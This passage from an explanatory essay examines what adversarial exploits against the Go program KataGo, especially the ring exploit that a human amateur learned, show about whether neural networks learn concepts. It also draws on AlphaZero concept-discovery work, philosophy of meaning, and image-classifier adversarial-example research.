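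The published games don't support Russell's further claim to the senators that an "average human player" could beat these programs. Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his level to that of an international master in chess and says readers probably couldn't do what he did. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary from the research organisation FAR AI, makes the more careful claim that the strategy is simple enough to teach to a person, who can then win unaided. Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial" to learn but not very difficult either, and Thubron reports an estimate that an intermediate or better player could use it.

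The argument depends more on how little Pelrine had to learn from the adversary's games than on how much skill the exploit requires. He already knew how to defend territory, connect his stones and carry out a capture. A small addition to that knowledge was enough to turn near-certain losses into wins.

### From a short rule to a large class of errors

The step from "a person can learn it" to "the errors have a pattern" comes from a discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The participants were arguing about whether a win counts as a person's own if a computer found the winning idea. One replied that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so a computer that trains a person has to supply something compressed that the person can unpack and apply to many positions. If a human coach supplied it, we would call it an insight, a tactic or a strategy.

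To play an exploit by hand, a person has to compress it heavily. If a program had only two plausible replies at each of its next 20 turns, a player would have to memorise about a million lines (2²⁰) to have an answer ready for each. Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits lasted 210 moves, so KataGo had about a hundred turns.

The explainer's recipe, which fits in a short paragraph, follows Pelrine's outline of an inner group, a ring and an outer wall. It adds that the player should start filling the ring's liberties even if a count of the race suggests that this can't work, because the program will usually play elsewhere. That advice would be terrible against a sound opponent, but it works here because the recipe includes a prediction about how the program will behave.

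The argument for a missing concept has four steps:

1. A person can carry only a short rule, so what Pelrine learned must be a short rule.
2. The rule works from many different positions.
3. The program's errors therefore form a large class that people can describe in the ordinary terms of the game.
4. The program therefore doesn't sort that class by the property that matters, which here is whether the stones can be captured.

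Without the second step, the argument would wrongly apply to memorized exploits too. A person can also beat a program by replaying the important moves from a game it lost, but this takes only a good memory and exposes a mistake in a single line of play. Tony Wang wrote in the same discussion that, to his team's knowledge, theirs was the first exploit to win consistently against top programs using substantial search without repeating specific sequences. Earlier weaknesses included a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, which developers had addressed with targeted countermeasures.

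The ring exploit also differs from a lucky hit because it gives the program many chances to escape. Suppose KataGo could save its ring on any of 30 turns and had an independent 10% chance of detecting the danger on each. It would miss the danger on all 30 turns only about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. To lose 97% of its games, as it did against the adversary at 4,096 visits, its chance of detecting the danger would have to be about 0.1% per turn. The 30 turns are only illustrative, but any similar number leads to the same conclusion. KataGo's misses can't be independent accidents, so whatever hides the danger on one turn still hides it on the next.

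The adversary's results show that much. But the adversary could run KataGo's network on any board, so it may have steered towards exact arrangements of stones that happened to confuse KataGo. Pelrine won with looser play, which is evidence against this.

Positions set up by hand provide further support. Wu reported in the discussion that he had tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three programs misjudged them badly. This is a cleaner test than a game because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Someone who knows only the description can set up a board and correctly predict that a program will misjudge it, even if the adversary rarely beats that program. Wu didn't say how many positions he tried, so the result doesn't show how large the class is.

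The first three steps are therefore well supported. The fourth is also sound if it means only that KataGo fails to tell which rings are in danger, but it doesn't establish why. People describe the class as "rings that the opponent has surrounded", but that describes the boards, and the fault in the network may have little to do with that description. For example, the passing exploit also follows a short rule and works on many boards. A person might first suspect a problem with the concept of a dead stone, but that was not what had gone wrong.

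### How much the evidence can establish

Bayes' rule can show how strongly a teachable exploit is evidence that a program's errors follow a pattern. Suppose the errors are either systematic, meaning they share a describable property, or scattered, meaning they occur for unrelated reasons. A participant in the LessWrong discussion described what the scattered case might look like. The adversary would play moves that seemed reasonable, KataGo would respond a little badly, and the adversary would eventually win without following a plan that a person could identify.

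Take the two possibilities as equally likely at the start. Suppose also that if the errors are systematic, there is a 40% chance that someone will find an exploit that people can learn, and that if they are scattered, the chance is 2%. Once people have learned one, the probability that the errors are systematic is

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.20 / 0.21 ≈ 95%

These inputs are invented. The evidence is strong because they make the discovery 20 times as likely if the errors are systematic as if they are scattered. A sceptic who began with a 10% chance that the errors were systematic would end at about 69%. Someone who began at even odds but thought that scattered errors would yield a teachable exploit 10% of the time would end at 80%. So people can disagree a good deal about the numbers and still conclude that the errors are probably systematic, though with less confidence.

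The calculation changes when systematic errors are divided into two types. KataGo may have no concept of a group's safety, or it may use an approximate rule that works in common positions but fails in some rare ones. Wu has proposed a rule of this kind for counting liberties. If each type starts at 25% and scattered errors start at 50%, and both types are equally likely to produce a teachable exploit, each type ends at about 48% and scattered errors end at about 5%. The evidence makes scattered errors unlikely, but it doesn't favor a missing concept over an approximate rule.

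A simpler example is a program that identifies leap years by checking whether the year divides by four. It is right about every year from 1901 to 2099 and wrong about 2100. A second program, which has memorised the answers for 1901 to 2099 and answers "leap year" for any other year, is also wrong about 2100. The advice "ask about 2100" defeats both programs, so its success doesn't show which one you have. Asking about 2101 does, because the program with the rule gets it right and the one with the memorised list gets it wrong.

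For KataGo, the equivalent evidence has to come from positions that the exploit doesn't produce. Its ordinary games already count against the most extreme version of the missing-concept view, which is that KataGo has nothing like a concept of liberties. A program like that would lose capturing races all the time, but KataGo wins them against professionals in positions it has never seen.

Someone who holds the missing-concept view can reply that a system has a concept only if what it learned also works in unfamiliar cases. By that standard, the program that divides by four doesn't have the concept of a leap year, and KataGo doesn't have the concept of a safe group. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it weakens the claim, because a system that learned an approximate rule now counts as lacking the concept. "KataGo lacks the concept" then means that KataGo misjudges whether some groups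 are safe, and no longer implies that it learned nothing like the concept.

### Exploits that nobody teaches

People hear about teachable exploits because somebody managed to teach them, so each success should count for less. Suppose researchers look at ten separate exploits against a program and publicise the one that people can learn. If each has a 2% chance of being teachable by luck, the chance that at least one is teachable is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the errors are systematic and each exploit has a 40% chance, it is above 99%. Finding at least one teachable exploit is then only about five times as likely if the errors are systematic, and the 95% in the earlier example falls to about 84%.

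This correction is small for KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports two exploits, the passing exploit and the ring exploit, and with two attempts instead of ten, the probability is still 94%. The correction matters more for anyone who surveys AI systems in general, collects the failures that make good stories, and concludes that most failures have a pattern people can grasp.

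Failure to teach an exploit is much weaker evidence than success. With the same numbers, the chance that nobody can learn the exploit is 60% if the errors are systematic and 98% if they are scattered. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the probability of systematic errors only to 38%, while a success raises it to 95%.

Many things can prevent a systematic error from becoming a teachable exploit. People may have no words for the property that the failures share. They may be unable to produce the right conditions, as with the stones that Lan and colleagues added to KataGo's positions. Often nobody has tried very hard. The contorted poses that defeated the simulated runner, for example, may share a property that affects the runner.

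### Teaching people what a machine knows

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have used teachability for the opposite purpose, to show that a machine has a concept. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reported many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

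They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they require that one player can pass it to another, who can then use it on a new problem. Inside the network, they represent a concept as a vector, which is a list of weights on the network's internal activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rated lower. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that satisfied

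v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those along a worse one. A vector that passes this test picks out something that is more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Most vectors found this way were of no use. Some stood for concepts that people already have, and others applied only to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, one that picked the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining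 vector fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, which removed 27.1% of those left. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests.

The team then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

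| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% (13 of 52) to 47% (24 of 51). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop immediately to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Because of that weakness, White could sacrifice the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

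The results are suggestive at best, because only four players took part, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and each player studied different concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely with players who search for such moves all the time. The study used random positions as a comparison for the networks but not for the grandmasters, so it can't rule this explanation out, and its evidence from the networks is stronger than its evidence from the players.

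In both the chess study and the Go exploit, people studied a program's games or plans, learned something general, and used it in new positions. They learned about a strength in chess and a weakness in Go, and we can tell which is which only from the results of the moves. Teachability is evidence that a program's behaviour follows a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the pattern comes from a concept the program has or one it lacks.

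The two cases also differ in that Schut and colleagues began with a vector inside the network, while Pelrine began with records of games. When a student learned from the vector, the lesson was evidence about that vector. Pelrine didn't need to know anything about the inside of KataGo's network, so his success doesn't identify any part of it where a concept is absent or badly formed.

The absence of a concept would be harder to demonstrate in any case. Schut and colleagues divide knowledge into what people and machines share, what only machines know and what only people know. On the missing-concept view, the safety of rings is something only people know. But their method finds only concepts that a sparse vector can represent, and they note that others may take a more complicated form. If a similar search of KataGo's network found no concept of a safe group, the concept might still be there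 in a form the search couldn't detect.

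## The case that the program has the concept but computes it with a rule that fails in rare positions

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, thinks its network does count liberties, but by a method that gives the wrong total when a group forms a large ring. He explained this in February 2023, posting as polytope in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. If he is right, KataGo resembles the program that finds leap years by dividing by four. Its rule works in almost every position, and the exploit creates one of the exceptions.

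### How a network can count liberties

KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer computes new numbers for every point on the board using only the previous layer's numbers for that point and the points around it. According to Wu's paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the first layer uses a 5×5 square of points and later layers use 3×3 squares. Information therefore moves one point per layer, apart from a few special layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

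A network of this kind could count the liberties of a long group by passing running totals along it. Suppose the network has counted three liberties to the east of a stone and one to the west, and the stone itself touches one more. The next layer passes a total of four to the west and two to the east. Adding three, one and the stone's own liberty gives five, the correct number for the group. Nobody programmed KataGo to do this, but Wu suggests that training, which adjusts each layer separately and keeps whatever improves the predictions, would easily arrive at such a method.

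The network's input already marks the stones of any group that has exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network only has to compute larger counts. But it seems able to do without these marks. Wu trained a version for about two days without them or the other Go-specific aids. It finished 161 rating points below the full version, and he estimates that the aids made training about 1.55 times as fast. The version without them still learned to play, which would be hard without some way of telling which groups are short of liberties.

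Limited range doesn't explain the failure either. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, and an ordinary block contains two three-by-three layers, so a total can travel about 80 steps, far enough to go all the way round a large ring. In Wu's 2019 design, two or three of the blocks also calculate averages and maximums over the whole board, which spreads information everywhere at once. But a whole-board average mixes many groups together, so it doesn't directly give the liberties of any one group.

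### Counting round a ring

An invented example shows how the method could go wrong. Take a ring of 24 stones in which every fourth stone touches one liberty, for a total of six. To keep things simple, let the totals travel clockwise only. At each step, every stone passes on the total it has received plus any liberty of its own. After k steps, the total arriving at a stone covers the k stones behind it, which is

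k × 6/24

After 24 steps the total is six, which is correct. But nothing marks the count as finished, so the next steps add the same liberties again. On a straight chain with the same number of stones and liberties, the count stops growing because nothing lies beyond the end of the chain.

| Steps | Total at the end of a straight chain | Total at any stone in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
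| 24 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 6 | 10 |
| 80 | 6 | 20 |

In a simple capturing race against a group with eight liberties, the ring loses whoever moves first, because it has only six. A network that has counted for 40 steps gets ten liberties for the ring, so it predicts that the ring will win and that a move to rescue it is unnecessary.

Stopping after 24 steps would fix this ring but not a ring of 16 or 30 stones. A general solution must track which liberties a total already includes. The most direct way would be to store, at each point, a separate number for each of the board's 361 points, but the network has only 256 numbers per point for all its purposes. More compact methods may exist, but Wu expects any correct method to use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

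Wu doesn't expect trouble with small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears constantly in ordinary games. But he estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators.

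Even so, 0.1% of KataGo's 56.6 million training games would be 56,600 games, far more than any person plays in a lifetime. But training trades off any gain in those games against losses in all the others. Suppose a large ring appears in one game in a thousand and the miscount matters in a tenth of those. A correct rule would then improve predictions in one game in 10,000, and a slight loss of accuracy elsewhere could cancel the benefit.

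Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general account, which is that convolutional networks find rings difficult and training contained too few of them. He said the details might be wrong.

### Breaking the ring

The explainer questions whether miscounting could be the whole story, because KataGo solves simpler problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if KataGo handles inside liberties well until a large ring is present, the ring must cause the trouble.

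He had also edited positions to test this. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, he broke the ring so that the surrounding stones no longer joined into one loop, but the inner group still couldn't get out. The misjudgement went away, whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with even smaller changes. In a position they constructed by hand, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones, which broke the ring without affecting the score, the liberties of any stone, the safety of any group or the best next moves. In a position from a game between one of the team and KataGo, they changed the colour of a single stone, which moved the score by at most one point and affected nothing else on that list. In both positions the ring was dead before and after the change, but many versions of KataGo's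 network evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

These comparisons are difficult to explain if KataGo has nothing like a concept of liberties. We wouldn't expect a network that couldn't detect how many liberties a group has to treat two boards differently when each group has the same number on both. The evidence is limited because Wu didn't publish a count of the positions he tried and Wang and colleagues describe only a few pairs, but each pair is a controlled test, unlike a whole game.

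Some other observations don't fit the simplest form of the explanation. Wang and colleagues found a game in which KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and they think the network probably treats such a shape as complete. A total that passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap. Perhaps it also passes between stones that the opponent can't realistically separate, which a strong player would regard as connected. In that case, an enemy stone that cuts the ring would matter more than a gap.

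The adversary's wins before it settled on rings showed that these networks also misjudge other large groups. Wang and colleagues describe older cases in which Go programs misjudged a very large group that was one move from capture, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. The liberty marks in KataGo's input are partly meant to fix this. Counting may therefore be unreliable for large groups in general, with rings as the case where the error is big enough and lasts long enough to survive a deep search.

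An inflated liberty count can't be the only fault, because KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays high until one move before the capture. By then the ring must be almost out of liberties, and the input should have marked the true number.

Miscounted eyes could fill this gap. If the network has counted one eye twice, it will treat the group as permanently safe, even when a mark shows that the group has only two liberties left. Wu evidently considered eyes when he prepared training examples for KataGo in December 2022. In a message that Wang and colleagues quote, he describes showing the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of "false" eyes that are in fact real.

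A false eye is an empty point that looks like an eye, but the stones around it aren't all connected to each other. The attacker can threaten some of them separately and force the defender to fill the point to save them. In a ring, those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, so the attacker can't threaten them separately and the eye is real. A network that uses only the stones near each eye can't distinguish this kind of real eye from a false one.

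The ring-breaking tests show that a closed loop matters, but they don't show that double counting is the reason. In ordinary play, a group that closes around weak enemy stones can usually capture them and use the space for eyes. A network might simply have learned that such a group is safe. If so, it would also change its judgement when somebody broke the ring, without having counted anything twice.

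Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping a ring at six liberties and varying the opposing group's liberties from four to thirty. If the network counts correctly, its predicted winner should change when the opposing group has about six. If it counts the ring's liberties as ten, the change should come at about ten, and its prediction would be correct again when the opposing group has many more than that. If it has learned that closed rings are safe, the opposing group's liberties should make no difference.

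### Two candidate concepts

Later in the discussion, Wu described two concepts that KataGo might have learned, which give the same answer in almost every game. One is the number of different empty points that touch a group G:

L(G) = the size of the set {p : p is empty and touches a stone of G}

This is the definition in the rules, and a set can't contain the same point twice. The other is a sum that starts at one stone and spreads through the group. Let e(s) be the number of empty points next to stone s. If the count reached s from a neighbouring stone t, the sum from s onwards is

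C(s, t) = e(s) + the sum of C(u, s) over every other stone u of the group that touches s

The count never goes straight back to the stone it just left, but it doesn't track the stones it visited earlier. The sum is complete on a branching group because every path ends at a tip, but a path around a ring never ends, so the formula gives no finite answer there. What a network computes in that case depends on how many layers it has.

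Even on branching groups, the sum needs a correction for empty points that touch more than one stone of the group. Three stones in an L shape have seven liberties, but adding up the empty points next to each stone gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, because the point inside the bend touches two of the stones and is counted twice. Wu's version subtracts something for such points. This correction is easy to learn because the shape is small and common.

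Wu considers the set more elegant mathematically and the sum simpler to compute. Programmers often meet the same difference when they write code to explore a network of connections. The program should keep a list of the places it has visited. Without the list, the code is shorter, needs less memory and works until it meets a loop. With the list added, the sum gives the same answer as the set. Wu thinks KataGo has learned something like the sum, but says he has no direct evidence.

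### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Wu offered the two concepts as a contribution to an argument about the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. The hypothesis is that some concepts suit the world so well that very different learners will all arrive at them. If it is true, an advanced AI would probably share many of our concepts, which would make it easier for people to understand the AI and specify what they want from it.

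According to the explainer, KataGo's failure counts against the hypothesis because KataGo had learned only something close to the right concepts, but how much this matters depends on how many such faults there are. KataGo might almost have the concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another exploit, which would be much more worrying.

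Another participant had the opposite intuition, that the exploit is a further example of natural abstraction, but in the errors in KataGo's concepts instead of in Go as a whole. On this view, the adversary searched among those errors and found a pattern that people can also recognise. The explainer's author wondered whether the point was that both programs must have more or less found the concepts of living groups and capturing races, since the exploit can be described in those terms.

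This reading shows that KataGo's errors have a structure, but the prediction still failed. KataGo's mistakes could follow a natural pattern even if it never learned the natural concept.

A third suggestion was that natural abstractions are real but hard to find, so a more capable system would find them. Someone replied that this is close to a contradiction, because it is hard to see what makes a concept natural if it is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it. They compared natural concepts to points of attraction in a continuous space of possible concepts. A learner that starts anywhere near the concept of a tree should end up with exactly that concept, not one that differs in a few odd cases. KataGo, however, seems to have learned a version of a liberty that agrees with the real one only almost everywhere, and a weak player can exploit the difference to win.

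Wu answered this with his pair of concepts. Almost nothing in ordinary games distinguishes the set from the sum, so a small difference in how easily a network learns each can determine which one it learns. The person who had called natural abstractions hard to find accepted that this weakens the claim that all learners converge. But they still thought it fair to say that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and they expected training for robustness to bring it closer.

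The evidence counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which near misses are never stable. A defender could still hold a weaker version, in which learners converge only where their data distinguishes the candidates. That may well be true, but it is less reassuring because nobody has a list of the cases the data doesn't cover.

Three other programs also misjudged Wu's ring positions. If they and KataGo all use the sum, these learners did converge, but on a different concept from ours. That would suggest that similar networks with similar training arrive at the same concepts, while a different kind of learner might not. Wu said he didn't know whether a transformer, another type of network, would do better. Researchers later tested a switch to a vision transformer as a defence, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*.

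People are also an awkward comparison. Somebody tells beginners what a liberty is on their first day, using a rule that refers to the set, so they don't have to work it out from the results of thousands of games. That all Go players share the concept therefore doesn't show that learners are naturally drawn to it. A fairer test would compare KataGo with people who had seen only positions and results.

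Whether a concept is simple may also depend on how the learner computes. In Go, a ladder is a forced chase in which each side has only one sensible move at every turn, often for dozens of moves. A person can follow it across the board with a finger, and Wang and colleagues note that it is often the first tactic a beginner learns. But Go networks struggle to tell whether the chase will succeed, even with thousands of search visits, and KataGo relies on a hand-written routine to supply the answer.

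### Knowing a rule and failing to apply it

To say that KataGo has the concept of a liberty and still fails, we have to separate what a system knows from what it does. Cognitive scientists do this with the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge that underlies an ability, and performance as the observable behaviour when a system uses that knowledge.

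For example, English speakers know how to put one clause inside another, but most lose track of "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died" because it overloads their memory. With a pencil and some time, they can work out which animal did what.

Firestone applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Some machines match human accuracy at a task but fail in ways no person would. Firestone asks how we can tell whether such a failure reflects a deep difference in ability or something superficial.

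KataGo has at least one failure that looks superficial in this sense. Wang and colleagues constructed a board on which Black can always win by following a simple rule. Black has several separate groups and must connect them all to capture a large white group. Whenever White plays between two black groups, Black must immediately connect them. Otherwise, Black can connect any two. When KataGo played this position against a copy of itself, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the rule, though simple, leaves no room for a single lapse. If Black had to respond correctly 20 times, a 2.5% error rate per response would produce about this many losses, since 0.975²⁰ is about 0.6.

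In the ring failure, KataGo repeats the same misjudgement turn after turn, which doesn't look like a series of lapses. If Wu is right, the network has learned the wrong rule for counting, which is a fault in its competence.

A system that has the right rule but lacks the time or memory to apply it should improve when given more. In the worked example, doubling the number of steps instead raises the miscount from 10 to 20. Real networks may not behave so simply, but extra depth alone doesn't seem to help. A 60-block KataGo network from just before the developers added the ring positions to training lost all 50 of its games against Wang and colleagues' adversary while using 200 visits a move.

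Search corrects some of the errors, but it can do this without the network ever counting correctly, by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture. This differs from giving a person a pencil, which helps them do the count.

To judge a capturing race, a player has to count each side's liberties and compare the totals. KataGo may compare them correctly and fail only at the counting, like an accountant who understands profit but uses a faulty calculator. We wouldn't normally take the calculator's errors as evidence that the accountant misunderstands profit. In KataGo, however, training produced both the counting and the comparing from the same kind of material, and there is no obvious way to separate the knowledge from the tool.

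Researchers could test whether only the counting is at fault by finding the count inside the network and replacing it with the correct number. If KataGo then judged the ring correctly, the rest of the network must have been using the count much as a Go player would. Wang and colleagues' study of the network's internal activity could help them locate the count.

### A mistake about liberties or a different concept

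If somebody found KataGo's count and it turned out to be Wu's sum, people could still disagree about whether KataGo counts liberties with a rule that gets rings wrong or perfectly applies a slightly different concept.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed a similar puzzle in the 1980s, called the disjunction problem. Suppose a person has a certain thought whenever they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the thought means "horse" and that the person is sometimes mistaken. But if a thought means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person is never wrong. To allow for error, a theory of meaning has to explain why the second description is incorrect.

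Fodor's own answer was that the mistakes depend on the correct cases, but not the other way round. Cows on dark nights cause the thought "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still cause it if cows didn't.

KataGo seems to pass this test. If a programmer added a record of visited points to the sum, the errors on rings would disappear and the ordinary counts would stay the same. Removing the counting altogether would remove both the errors and the ordinary counts. The errors therefore depend on the ordinary counts, which favours saying that KataGo misapplies the concept of a liberty. But the choice of repair assumes that the set is the right answer. The sum itself treats rings and branching groups in the same way, and neither result depends on the other.

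Another approach is to ask what the count is for. Training kept it because it helped predict captures, which depend on real liberties, so perhaps it stands for real liberties. Fodor's objection to such theories is that a history of success can't determine which of two equally successful descriptions is correct. The objection applies strongly here because the set and the sum gave the same number in nearly all of KataGo's training games, and so predicted captures equally well.

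When a person makes a mistake, we usually have more evidence about what they understand. A child counting the plates on a round table may forget where they started and reach ten when there are six. We say the child can count but lost their place, because the child will agree it was a mistake and get the right answer once somebody marks the first plate. KataGo can't discuss its mistakes, so we have to look at how it behaves under other conditions.

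For a fixed version of KataGo, the two descriptions differ only in wording. They assign the same number to every group on every board and predict the same lost games, so a player who wants to exploit the program can use either.

The descriptions do differ if they include predictions about how training will change the program. If KataGo has the right concept except for one missing check, training on some rings should teach it the check, and it should then also correctly judge rings of other sizes in other parts of the board. If it has no general way to represent rings, it may learn only the examples it sees.

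A participant in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described what the second outcome could look like. A network that can't recognize rings in general learns to guard against them in the top left corner, because the adversary has been building them there. The adversary switches to the top right and wins again. The network then learns to avoid the new trap but forgets the old one, and the cycle continues. Wu's early impression of retraining fell between these extremes. KataGo's judgement of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months, but he noted many distinct tactical cases, some of which seemed harder to learn than others.

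## The case that human execution says little about what the program has learned

The missing-concept view and the approximate-rule view both treat Pelrine's wins as evidence of what KataGo has learned. A sceptic can object that the wins are mainly evidence about people. Pelrine could use the flaw because it happens to fit the words and ideas that Go players already have, and another flaw that looks like noise to us may be just as systematic. People who clearly have a concept also fall for tricks, so a trick that works on KataGo doesn't show that KataGo lacks the concept.

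### Patterns that people can't read

The first objection came from work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that input perturbations exploit patterns that predict the right answer. Researchers had often thought that perturbations exploited accidents, such as quirks of high-dimensional inputs or of a limited set of training images.

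They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. Take a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is useful if, on average over images x and their labels y, it agrees with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ from a permitted set of small ones:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

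A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Such a feature can be very accurate. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel is on average 0.002 above some midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.002 below it in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single pixel is almost useless for distinguishing the two. But the sum of all the pixels' differences from the midpoint averages +20 for cats and −20 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 10. The sign of that sum therefore gives the right animal about 97.7% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.004, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file, the average sum for cats falls from +20 to −20. The sign then gives the wrong animal about 97.7% of the time, though the picture looks the same.

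To find out whether real classifiers use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on little else:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training image, say a dog, and picked a target class, say "cat".
3. They perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier called it a cat.
4. They saved the altered image with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone.
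6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set is full of mistakes, because it contains pictures of dogs labelled as cats. The team picked the target class at random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog as a cat. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a nine-class selection from the larger collection ImageNet. Guessing would score 10% on the first and 11% on the second.

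| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a classifier that learned from the visible content of those images would call dogs cats and get almost every ordinary picture wrong. The trained classifier was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary pictures.

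Training rewards an image classifier for using whatever predicts the label, with no preference for the features a person would use, such as a cat's ears and whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon" because a feature counts as fragile only by a standard of similarity that people chose.

If this is right, whether a person can execute an exploit depends largely on how well human vocabulary describes the flaw. Go players have words for rings, walls and liberties. A flaw that depended on a weighted combination of forty scattered points could be just as systematic, but nobody could exploit it by hand. Lan and colleagues may have exploited a flaw of this sort when they added stones to KataGo's positions.

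The argument fits images better than it fits Go. People decide what counts as a picture of a cat, so a perturbed picture is misclassified only by their standard. In Go, the rules determine whether a ring is captured, and KataGo trained on results that those rules produced. When it estimates its chance of winning at 99% and then loses the ring, it is wrong by the standard of its own training. For Go, the argument supports only a narrower point, which is that an error isn't necessarily random or shallow just because people can't exploit it by hand.

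### How alien the patterns are

Researchers have since questioned whether non-robust features are separate from the features people recognise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) consider whether non-robust features might respond to artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise. Alternatively, they might respond to a small part of something recognisable, like the texture of a dog's nose, which looks meaningless alone but normally appears with the rest of the dog.

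To tell these apart, they trained classifiers on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the classifiers would rely on non-robust features. They then built test images meant to contain only robust features by changing an unrelated picture until a classifier they had hardened against perturbations responded to it as it did to, say, a dog. If non-robust features respond only to separate artefacts, the classifiers trained on relabelled images should do no better than chance on these test images.

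On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, depending on how strongly the team had hardened the other classifier. The one trained with the fixed rule scored 11% to 14%, even though any robust pattern it had learned would have pushed it towards a wrong answer. On the ImageNet pictures, the fixed-rule classifier scored 22% to 24%, about twice chance. These scores are modest, since an ordinary classifier scored 56% to 80% on the same CIFAR-10 test images. But they suggest that some perturbations work by disturbing fragments of the patterns that people use. An error that looks like noise could then be an error about part of a concept, which would make concept failure harder to distinguish from noise.

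Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that predicting a label is too easy a test of whether a pattern captures something about what is pictured. If somebody stamped a meaningless mark on every cat picture, a classifier would learn to use the mark. A pattern that captures something about cats should also help a network that trains without labels. The researchers trained networks without labels to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activations and compared its accuracy with what the same training achieved on ordinary images.

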